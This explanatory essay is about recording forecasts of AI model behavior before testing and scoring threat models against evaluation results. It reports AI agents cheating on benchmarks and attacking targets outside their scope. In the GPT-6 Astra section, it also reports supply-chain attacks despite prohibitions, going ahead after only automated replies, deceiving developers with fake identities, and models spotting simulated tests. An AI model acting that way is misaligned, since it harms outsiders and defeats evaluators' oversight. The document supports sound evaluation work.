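# Recording predictions of AI model behavior before testing, and scoring threat models by the results

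## What a recorded prediction can show about a threat model

Before a company releases an AI model, people can write down what they expect it to be able to do and how they expect it to misbehave, then later compare those predictions with what happened. The practice borrows from medicine and the social sciences, where researchers register their plans before they look at data. In AI, it can be used to check threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system could cause harm, covering who or what acts, by which steps, and with which capabilities or tendencies. In a threat model for biological weapons, for example, a person without laboratory training might ask a chatbot for help, the chatbot might supply a workable procedure and correct the person's mistakes, and the person might end up with a pathogen they could not have made alone. Each step is a claim that could turn out false. According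 to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), in the threat models common among major developers, their products help build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and automate AI research itself.

Developers use evaluations to look for evidence on these claims. An evaluation tests what a model can do (a capability, such as finding a flaw in software) or what it tends to do (a propensity, such as claiming to have run a search it never ran). Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. Red-teaming is less scripted. People try to make a model fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses, often by searching for inputs that induce undesirable behavior (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

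### Why a release decision contains a guess

Testers can try only a small part of what users will later do with a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release often fail to predict behavior in the real world. It cites a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores still stayed close to those of more reliable models. Other researchers found that putting a harmful request into the past tense could be enough to get around a model's safety training. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes good conduct in a test harder to interpret.

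Capability tests also show very little when a model fails, because a different prompt, better tools or more training might have let it succeed, whereas a success shows that the model can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes this point with the example of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, one type of flaw in the benchmark. A project called Naptime then gave the same model different scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with tools and organizes its steps), and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

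Red-teamers who fail to get dangerous help from a model have learned only that they failed. Before concluding that the model is safe to release, someone has to judge how closely the tests resemble real-world use, how hard the testers tried compared with a real attacker, and whether they looked for the right things. Much of that judgment comes from the threat model, which usually nobody scores.

### Pre-registration and forecasts of research results

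Pre-registration means putting predictions, and the rules for judging them, in a dated record that nobody can change unnoticed, before anyone knows the outcomes. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure in experimental science, where the record is mostly a plan of analysis. A researcher fills in a form on a registry such as OSF or AsPredicted, giving the hypotheses, the sampling plan, the data to exclude and the outcome that will count. The registry produces a time-stamped document, which the researcher can publish at once or keep private for a while. Experimental psychology, medicine and economics widely adopted the practice in the decade or so before 2023, when researchers found that they could not replicate many published experiments.

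Recording predictions before testing guards against researchers choosing, often without noticing, whichever question makes their results look best once they have seen the data. Hofman and colleagues give an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be close to 100% accurate, because very few posts do. When the same approach is used on the same data to predict how many re-posts each post will get, it explains about 35% of the variation. A team that chooses between these questions afterwards can report either a strong result or a weak one. AI developers have the same freedom if they decide only after testing what their threat model implied. Registering predictions does not remove this freedom, but it lets readers see which choices were made before testing, and it leaves a record of studies whose results were never published.

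Researchers can register tests for AI models that do not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) committed to its datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds on March 25, 2026, and then ran the protocol on six models that came out later.

A registered plan need not include a prediction of the result. In *Predict science to improve science*, the economists DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) proposed collecting such predictions systematically, for three reasons. Readers judge a finding partly by how surprising it is, but researchers don't regularly record what they believed beforehand. A record would also help studies that find no effect, which journals rarely publish, by showing when experts had expected a large one. And a team that tracks its own forecasts over several years learns whose guesses deserve weight, which helps it decide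 what to study next. Vivalt added, in The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice*, that a surprising result may mean something is wrong with either the study or the experts' beliefs.

If an AI model does something that its testers had given a 2% chance, the test or the threat model may be faulty. Having the prediction on record gives the testers a reason to check both.

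### Chan's proposal for prediction evaluations

Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published in April 2024 on the Centre for the Governance of AI's research blog, turns these ideas into a procedure for AI models. In what he calls a prediction evaluation, an actor, such as a company's evaluation team, sees a model's results on an initial set of tests and predicts how it will behave on a separate set that the actor cannot run. A judge then grades the predictions against the results. Chan reasons that an actor who cannot predict how a model will do on additional tests probably cannot predict how it will behave in the real world either.

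His worked example supposes a licensing regime in which developers of high-risk models need a regulator's approval before release. A developer has submitted a model along with its own test results, and the parties then go through six steps:

1. The regulator builds a second set of tests. They cover the same category of task as the developer's own, but with a wider variety of inputs.
2. The regulator puts the developer in a controlled and monitored environment, where it cannot run the new tests on the model.
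3. The regulator gives the developer a detailed description of the new tests.
4. For each test, the regulator asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
5. The developer hands over its answers.
6. The regulator compares the answers with what the model does.

If the developer predicts little better than chance, which Chan puts at about 50% for yes-or-no questions, the regulator has evidence that the developer does not understand how its results carry over to new conditions. The regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer predicts better. The developer could run the tests instead of the regulator, but Chan warns that it might adjust the reported results to fit its predictions.

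The 50% baseline is useful only if the model passes about half the tests. If the model passes 90 tests out of 100, a developer who predicts "yes" every time will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Chan's other baseline works better here. It is the score of a control group whose members know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computing power was used to train it. They would also notice that large models usually pass, so the developer needs more specific knowledge to beat them. A developer who does worse than the control group probably lacks a strong understanding of its own model.

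What a prediction can show about a threat model depends heavily on how much the second set of tests differs from the first. Chan suggests changing the tools available to the model or, if the concern is chemical weapons, testing with different weapons from those in the initial tests. He also suggests limiting what the predictors know, how much time they have and how much they can interact with the model, but not so tightly that even a well-understood model becomes impossible to predict.

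Chan credits an earlier post with a brief version of the idea. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger (2023) worried that a capable model might deceive its testers whatever tests they ran. He proposed instead judging developers on how well they understand what sort of model they got and why. He considered prediction as one way to measure that understanding, but found it inadequate for two reasons. First, skill at predicting the cases that people can test may not carry over to the case they care about most, such as a model that turns on its developers once it has the chance, because nobody can stage that case in advance. Second, prediction doesn't always require understanding. Hubinger wrote that if he could use any method, he could simply train another similar model and see what it does.

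Chan's limits on computing power and on contact with the model partly close off that shortcut. They don't help with situations that nobody can stage in a test, so a good score cannot certify that a model is safe. A bad score is easier to use, because a developer who mispredicts ordinary, testable behavior gives people reason to doubt its claims about behavior they cannot test.

### Test results, deployed behavior and future models

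Predictions about AI models have at least three kinds of object, and success with one says only so much about the others.

Predictions about the result of a given test are the easiest to check, because the tasks and the model already exist and the result arrives within hours or days. Even so, precise predictions are hard to make. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports that language models, working from a description of a benchmark, gave useful signals about which benchmarks would be harder than others but had trouble predicting exact scores. A predictor that does well on one test may also do poorly on another. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to predict how much each of 288 proposed changes would alter the score of a machine-learning system. They measured accuracy with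 R², the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. The predictors were AI systems and the questions were unrelated to harm, but the eight tasks were all of one family, and a regulator who had seen only the first score would have badly misjudged the second.

Chan separates two things a person would have to know to predict a model's behavior after release: which conditions it will meet and how it will behave under them. His procedure addresses only how the model will behave, since the regulator writes the tests and describes them to the developer. After release, users bring requests that no tester thought of, so a developer with a perfect score in Chan's exercise could still be wrong about how often a given misbehavior occurs because it misjudged what people would ask. Predicting such rates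 directly requires some picture of real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took theirs from past conversations when they forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. A good score on that kind of forecast is evidence about common failures, but it provides little evidence about very rare events or about what a determined attacker could extract, because few users are determined attackers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of the method, in its experiments, at about one message in 200,000.

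A forecaster can test only existing models, not the abilities of models that nobody has built yet. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers' safety policies often assume a warning period, in which a milder precursor ability appears before the dangerous one. If the two appear together, or the gap between them is shorter than the interval between tests, the tests give no warning. A forecaster who has correctly predicted three generations of models has shown that the trend held for three generations. That record is somewhat useful for planning, but it is weak evidence about a break in the trend, and the forecaster may have no idea why a particular model fails at a particular task. Conversely, a team that understands an existing model thoroughly may have no special insight into its successor.

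### A skilled forecaster with a poor threat model

People can make good forecasts even when their account of the danger is wrong. Suppose two teams disagree about why models fail at cyberattacks. Team A thinks the models cannot find the flaw in the target. Team B thinks they find flaws well enough but lose track of what they are doing during a long operation. The last two models succeeded in 15% and 20% of simulated attacks, both teams predict 25% for the next one, and it succeeds in 26%. This result gives no reason to prefer either account, because both teams got their number by extrapolating the trend. They could have tested their disagreement by predicting how often the model would succeed if the testers told it the flaw at the start, since Team A should expect a large increase and Team B hardly any.

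Extrapolation is hard to beat in practice. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* reports two tournaments in which teams of social scientists made monthly predictions about topics such as political polarization and life satisfaction. On average, they did no better than simple statistical models, such as a historical mean or a straight line through past data, and no better than the pooled guesses of 802 members of the public. Scientists with expertise in the subject were more accurate. In AI, too, it is hard to predict more accurately than by assuming that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one, as Williams and colleagues found with GPT-5.4.

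A predictor may be accurate without being able to explain its predictions. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a language-model system that outperformed human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. Its developers call it a black box and concede that it may rely on spurious features of the ideas. Such a system could help a safety team decide what to test first, but its track record would not support a claim about how an attack would unfold.

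A correct threat model can also score badly. Anyone who had expected GPT-4 Turbo to exploit most of the buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2 would have been right about the model but scored badly against the original 5% result. A correct threat model can also lose points because its holder is bad at turning beliefs into probabilities. And a score covers only the questions asked. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators have to know which capabilities to investigate, so a team can answer every question correctly without having asked about the most important danger.

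A score bears on a threat model only if the threat model produced the prediction and a rival account or a plain extrapolation produced a different one. Chan suggests that judges also grade the reasoning behind each prediction, to stop developers from exaggerating a model's abilities in order to avoid the more serious error of underestimating them. Written reasoning would also show whether Team A had used its threat model or only extrapolated from earlier results.

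### Two objections from Chan himself

Chan doubts that recording predictions before testing is always worth the effort. A developer who is unsure whether its test results will generalize could run more tests instead. If those also suggest that the model is safe, he writes, the developer might be justified in trusting it even though some individual results were surprising.

This argument seems right for behavior that is common and easy to test, but it gets weaker as the behavior gets rarer. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A sample of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing even one such failure, but a product that handles a hundred million would produce about ten. When a failure is too rare for tests to catch reliably, the developer has to rely on its understanding of the model, and its record of surprises on the tests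 it did run is one of the few measures of that understanding. Recording predictions can also take little extra work. Teams that already plan to run the tests can write down their expectations first, which is where Chan thinks experiments should start.

He also worries that accuracy may vary little between predictors or between the models they predict. If everyone is about equally bad at predicting, a regulator can't learn anything specific to one developer by scoring its predictions.

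Evidence since 2024 suggests that predictors differ in accuracy. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts on 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters who did well on one study tended to do well on others, and a group of "superforecasters" stood out for their accuracy. Expertise in the field did not raise accuracy, and more confident forecasters were on average less accurate, so a regulator could not pick good predictors just by their credentials or confidence. Bansal and colleagues compared five AI models on the same experiments and found that overall R² ranged from 0.13 to 0.49. Neither study asked anyone to predict dangerous behavior, and neither compared AI developers with one another, which is the comparison a regulator would need. Chan observes that if developers turned out to be equally poor at prediction, that would be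 useful to learn once, but there would be less reason to repeat the exercise for every model.

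## Turning a threat model into questions with clear answers

A threat model is usually a story about how harm could happen. Scoring it requires identifying the claims the story depends on and turning each one into a question. Each question then needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for matching each possible outcome to an answer.

### The assumptions behind a safety argument

Some of these claims are about the world, such as the claim that a novice could follow a model's laboratory instructions. Others are about the tests, and developers often leave them unstated. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers typically argue that an existing model is safe. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm and design proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the dangerous activity. They then try to get the model to do these tasks. If it can't,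 they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability too.

That inference needs three assumptions. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm. A model that cannot do the proxy task must also be unable to do the real one. The evaluators' elicitation, meaning their effort to draw out the model's capabilities, must also have been thorough enough to reveal any ability it has.

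Arguments about future models need seven assumptions. Several are versions of the same three assumptions, applied to precursor abilities. Precursors must also be necessary for the dangerous ability, and the warning period must be long enough. Finally, evaluators must track everything that makes models more capable and use that information to make accurate forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that there was no track record to support confidence in such forecasts.

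They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They think developers might be able to justify some assumptions about misuse, because evaluators can study what human attackers would do. They are more pessimistic when the assumptions concern AI systems acting on their own, because these systems may find routes to harm that no person would notice.

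A justification can persuade the experts and still be wrong, but if developers also turn each assumption into a prediction, people can check it. To test the proxy assumption, suppose the proxy is a set of short hacking puzzles and the more realistic test is a simulated company network. A developer could predict that no model scoring below 20% on the puzzles will take over the network. A single low-scoring model that took over the network would refute the prediction. Testers would have to run the network test on models that scored below 20%, though they might otherwise skip it for those models to save money.

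A developer could test its elicitation by predicting that a second team with ten times as much compute will raise the model's score by less than five points. Such a prediction would have failed for GPT-4 Turbo when Naptime changed the model's scaffolding. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that raising the limits on agents' compute changes their measured capability and how fast AI appears to be advancing.

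A developer can also predict that there will be a warning period, meaning that at least one model will pass the precursor test and fail the dangerous-ability test before any model passes both. Suppose the precursor appears in models trained with an amount C of computing power, and the dangerous ability appears at 3C. The developer tests a new model each time training compute grows fourfold, and the tests happen to fall at 0.9C and 3.6C. The first test finds neither ability and the second finds both, so the prediction is false. The developer learns that the warning system doesn't work, but too late to benefit from a warning.

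Nobody can directly test whether the list of threats is complete, but a forecaster can predict that testers will report no harmful behavior outside it. A single unlisted harmful behavior would show that the list was incomplete.

### From a decision to a threshold

A threat model can generate hundreds of questions, most of which don't matter to anyone's decision. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, suggest starting with the decision and working down from it to the questions. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official cares about the next year, one jurisdiction, and attackers who already work at the facilities.

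Those facts rule out many questions. Insiders already know the site and can program, so the official learns little by asking whether the model can teach programming or research a target from outside. Gekker and colleagues look for abilities that remove a bottleneck for the attacker, handle the hardest part of the work, or let the attacker operate on a much larger scale. They choose the ability to move from one computer to others inside a network. They suggest a possible threshold, which is that the model's code could probably make these moves without standard security software detecting it.

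They set three conditions for any threshold. Evaluators must be able to measure it without great difficulty, crossing it must make the threat more likely, and experts who see the results must be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it. They consider the last condition crucial and want experts to raise their disagreements while designing the test. "Undetected with high probability" would not meet that condition, because two experts could disagree about whether an 80% evasion rate is high. A forecaster needs a specific evasion rate, a list of security products and a rule for what counts as detection.

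### Types of question

A rate question is about how often something happens, such as the percentage of runs in which a coding agent deletes files it wasn't asked to delete. People who agree that a failure is possible may give different answers if some think it is rare and others expect it every week.

In a threshold question, forecasters predict whether a result will cross a set threshold. This format suits safety policies, which often require an action when a threshold is crossed, but it discards information. If the threshold is 50%, the question resolves as "no" whether the result is 2% or 49%, although 49% should worry a developer much more.

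When a test is artificial and produces failures far more often than ordinary use would, its absolute failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Forecasters can still predict whether the new model will do something more or less often than the old one on the same test. This question is most useful when two accounts of the model imply opposite answers.

Date questions test beliefs about the pace of progress. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardest simulated attack on a company network. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 attempts, according to the article. Date questions can take years to resolve. They also have to specify whether the date is when the event happened or when it was disclosed, since a developer may discover a break-in weeks after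 it happened.

Some questions need a condition because a forecast can change what happens. If a forecaster's warning that criminals will misuse a model prompts the developer to add a safeguard, the misuse may never occur, and an unconditional forecast would count as wrong. Asking "If the developer adds no new safeguard, how many cases of misuse will it report by June?" avoids this, because judges void the question if the developer adds one. The answer still doesn't measure the safeguard's effect, since developers may omit safeguards only from models they consider harmless, and those models would have caused few cases anyway. Conditional questions provide the best evidence about causes when testers control the condition and run the test both with and without it.

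All these questions are limited to what their writers thought to ask about. In an open question, forecasters name behaviors that are not on the list or estimate how many such behaviors testers will report. Open questions are harder to judge, because someone has to decide whether a reported behavior is new or a variant of a listed one, but they are the only type that can reveal what the threat model left out.

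### What the resolution criteria have to fix

*PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for AI evaluations in which the team fixes its goals, measures of success, methods and analysis before collecting data. The team must document and explain any later changes to the plan. Forecasters need at least this much detail about the test, because a small change to it can turn a good prediction into a bad one.

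The criteria should start by naming the exact model version. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version from OpenAI. The criteria should also name the version of any older model used for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than those OpenAI originally reported on.

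Safeguards can change both how often a model produces bad outcomes and how it compares with other models. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with opportunities to do something the user would not want, such as making an unauthorized purchase. Without a policy telling the model when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. With the policy, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's without the policy but less than three times Astra's with it, so a question about how much safer Astra is needs to specify whether the policy is in place.

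Forecasters also need to know how much elicitation the testers will do, including the tools, computing budget and any extra training, and how many attempts the model or its attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would then have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Real attempts are rarely independent, but the question should still state how many are allowed. The security company Gray Swan estimated that hidden malicious instructions would get past Astra's defenses 8.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 27.0% of the time if the attacker had 15 attempts per scenario.

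A rate needs a denominator. In a routine AISI test of hacking ability, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations outside the simulated networks. The test compared two of these networks, using seven models and 122 runs in total, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unsanctioned actions. The model's failure rate isn't two in 122, or 1.6%, because the 122 runs were spread over seven models and both actions could have come from a single run.

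The criteria should also name the grader. When OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents would misbehave inside the company, another language model read each agent's written reasoning and flagged problems. The company also found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than its predecessor's. Part of any drop in flags could therefore come from the grader missing more misbehavior, and a prediction of fewer flags could prove correct even if the agents misbehaved just as often.

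A time window determines which results count. OpenAI published Astra's system card on September 3, 2026. On September 22, it revised the model's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the earlier test. A question about those scores could have resolved to either the original or the revised scores, depending on the question's rules.

The criteria also need a rule for broken runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the Zero Energy runs it completed, while an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. Its success rate was 100% of completed runs, or 92% of runs started. AISI also made a setup mistake that let the models start further inside the network than it intended. Someone who had predicted failure could object that their prediction was about a different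 test. The criteria can void a question after such an error or let it stand, but judges should not make that choice after seeing who benefits.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on one missing rule. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

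| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

If a forecaster had predicted that the model's time horizon would exceed 24 hours, the prediction would be wrong under METR's standard method and right under either of the alternatives. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

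How to score cheating depends on the threat model. If the worry is that a model could do weeks of legitimate research without help, cheating should count as failure, because copying a hidden answer is no evidence that the model can do the research. If the worry is that the model breaks rules when it gets stuck, cheating is the outcome of interest and needs its own question. Scoring either question correctly depends on METR noticing the cheating. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the criteria should specify that wording too.

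METR does not consider any of the three values robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Good criteria therefore also cover the case where the evaluator publishes a number but does not consider it robust, and the simplest solution is to void the question.

### A worked example: an agent outside its scope

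One claim about coding agents, which are language models that write and run software over many steps, is that they act outside the scope their users give them. A fuller threat model might be that an agent cannot solve its task by permitted means, notices a route outside its instructions, takes it, and harms someone who has nothing to do with the task.

"Scope" can mean the instructions the agent received or the limits its user intended. In the incident with the 122 runs, AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks, and it gave them live internet access to download tools. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use that access. An agent that attacked an outside website would have exceeded AISI's intentions, but people could argue about whether it had disobeyed an instruction. The questions below therefore define scope by the user's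 intended limits and treat explicit prohibitions as a separate condition.

AISI later built a simulation to study this behavior in GPT-6 Astra before its release. The agent faced a difficult cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and the internet, so no real system was at risk. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the separate filters that normally block such activity. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

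Most of the questions are resolved by AISI's grading of its simulation with classifiers off, using results published by the end of September 2026. Two questions concern real systems and need separate criteria. The answers can already be looked up, so these questions illustrate how to resolve a question but aren't evidence that anyone forecast well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the 29.2% and 6.3% figures from AISI's results of September 28.

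| Question | Type | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| In what share of runs will Astra attack targets outside its scope if the instructions don't mention internet access? | Rate | 60 of 499, or 12.0% (OpenAI) |
| Will it do so at least once in 500 runs if the instructions rule out internet access? | Threshold | Yes, in 2 of 500 runs (OpenAI) |
| If testers add that prohibition, will the rate fall by at least half? | Conditional | Yes, it falls about thirtyfold (OpenAI) |
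| Will Astra complete supply-chain attacks in a larger share of runs than GPT-5.6 Sol? | Direction | Yes, 29.2% against 6.3% (Help Net Security) |
| If Astra asks for permission and gets only an automated reply, how often will it go ahead? | Conditional rate | Unclear |
| Will a developer confirm by the end of 2026 that its agent broke into a real outside system during a test? | Date | Yes, in July 2026 (Help Net Security) |
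| In what share of real coding sessions will Astra exceed its scope in the three months after release? | Rate | Unresolved |
| Which out-of-scope behaviors will testers report that no other question names? | Open | At least one, the use of fake identities to deceive software developers (OpenAI) |

The question about permission is harder to resolve than it looks. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time and proceeded after receiving only automated messages 27% of the time. The card doesn't state whether the 27% is a share of all runs or of the runs in which Astra asked. If it is a share of all runs, and Astra had asked in every run where it proceeded this way, the answer is 33%. Otherwise it may be 27%.

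The figures for out-of-scope attacks are more likely to mislead, because each looks usable. The system card, published on September 3, gives 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Help Net Security gives 29.2% for completed supply-chain attacks, without the number of runs. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap, because sampling error over 499 independent runs would usually leave the rate between about 9% and 15%. The two figures must therefore rest on different runs, conditions or ways of counting. A forecast of 12% would be almost exactly right by the system card's figure but too low by a factor of more than two by Help Net Security's, so the question has to name the document that will be used to score it.

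Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a cheating rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's cyber evaluations, where cheating meant taking any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. A forecaster who assumed that Astra would behave like its predecessor could have taken 12.6% as the baseline and then seen 12.0% in the system card. The forecast would have looked very accurate and suggested that nothing had changed, even though the two figures come from different tests of different behavior. In the only like-for-like comparison, the rate rose more than fourfold, from 6.3% to 29.2%.

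The question "Will the new model exceed its scope more often than the old one?" resolves as yes on AISI's test but no on two OpenAI tests, so the increase on AISI's test doesn't establish that Astra is generally more likely to exceed its scope. In one OpenAI test, the model faced extremely hard hacking problems and could instead attack a part of the testing system that was not its assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that part in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In the other, which simulated coding work inside OpenAI, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

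These results count against a threat model in which respect for scope is a single trait that rises or falls between models. Astra might instead obey explicit limits but ignore implied ones when it is stuck. That fits the fall from 60 attacks to two after AISI clarified the instructions, but not OpenAI's hacking test, where Astra respected an implied limit. Perhaps the kind of target matters, or perhaps OpenAI's training, which penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, carried over to one test better than to the other. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by predicting the results and then running both tests with the same targets.

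It is also uncertain how well the answers apply to real systems. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies that revealed the simulation. Anthropic saw a similar problem when it recreated an incident involving its own model Mythos 5. Two newer models took harmful actions in the recreation, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. If models attack only when they correctly believe the environment is simulated, attack rates in simulations overstate the danger. However, AISI points out that in earlier real incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting. A forecaster can turn this into another conditional question by asking how often Astra attacks in runs where its reasoning never mentions a simulation.

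## Choosing the forecasters and sealing their predictions

Once an evaluator has fixed the questions and their resolution criteria, it makes sense to ask several groups for predictions, because the people who know most about a model tend to have a stake in the result, and people without a stake often know little about the model. The evaluator also has to control what the forecasters see before they answer and be able to prove later that nobody changed an answer.

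### People who could make the predictions

The red-teamers who will run a test know which attacks they plan to try and what worked on earlier models, but their predictions may affect the result. A red-teamer who has predicted that a model will resist every attack may give up slightly early, and one who has predicted a breach may keep going until it happens, even if both are honest. Evaluators can limit this by fixing the number of attempts in advance, or by having one red-teamer predict the result of a test that a colleague runs.

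The developer's staff know how they trained the model and may have seen a fault in a half-trained version. But their employer wants to release the model, which gives them a reason to make reassuring forecasts. Staff who fear that a regulator will penalize underestimates may exaggerate instead. Chan suggests that the regulator could look for developers who consistently overestimate across several exercises.

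Outside experts know about the danger itself. A virologist knows which laboratory steps most beginners fail at, and a security specialist knows whether a hacking puzzle resembles a real network. But they may know much less about AI. An expert who last tried a chatbot a year ago has an outdated idea of what the models can do.

Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, are practiced at finding base rates and stating probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares them with domain experts. In 2022, 169 people from the two groups made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the groups were about equally accurate overall. An evaluator therefore has little reason to expect a large difference between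 them on general questions, though experts might still do better on narrow technical ones.

Good forecasting habits can mislead people about AI. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asked professional forecasters and AI bots a question about how AI entrants would do in its Quarterly Cup. Two of those entrants were in 277th and 299th place at the time. The professionals gave the event a 0.7% chance, the bots gave it 81%, and it happened. The bots made the better forecast even though they had failed to find the current rankings and were simply optimistic about AI progress. This result is a reason to record each forecaster's reasoning along with the probability, though one such case doesn't justify preferring bots.

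### Extrapolation

Every exercise should include a trend line as a baseline, because extrapolating one takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on a forecaster who has a stake in the result. But a trend line contains no information about what the developer changed. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to score 49 models on emotional-support conversations. Scores for knowing when not to give advice had generally improved as models became more capable, but they fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The average over nine qualities fell by only 0.32, so someone who extrapolated the average would have been nearly right about it but would have missed the much larger drop in this one quality.

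Forecasters can also extrapolate from signals inside a model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained small language models and watched for a component that forms before a model can copy repeated sequences. Howe then fixed a rule that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 training steps after the component. The rule held in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a new artificial language. But halving the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap, so the rule would have failed. Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a proportion and froze the new rule, which held in five new runs. This method requires a known internal precursor, and Howe acknowledges that none is known for most of the capabilities that worry people.

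A trend forecast can change depending on which past models someone includes and what curve they fit, so the evaluator should seal the data and the formula along with the human predictions.

### AI forecasters on ordinary questions

AI forecasters are cheaper and faster than human ones. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, while one AI forecasting company takes ten minutes and spends a few dollars. An evaluator with hundreds of questions could give them all to an AI system and ask human forecasters only the few that matter most to the release decision.

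Whether that is wise depends on how accurate the AI systems are. On ordinary questions, the best of them are now about as good as top humans. Typical examples from Metaculus are how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI will file for a stock-market listing by a certain date. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. A team of all 274 bots still lost by about 12 points, so only the best systems match the professionals.

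The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a different set of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that conclusion. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are specific. The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from July 2024, and the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. The Metaculus results are stronger evidence because the professionals and the bots answered the same questions in the same season.

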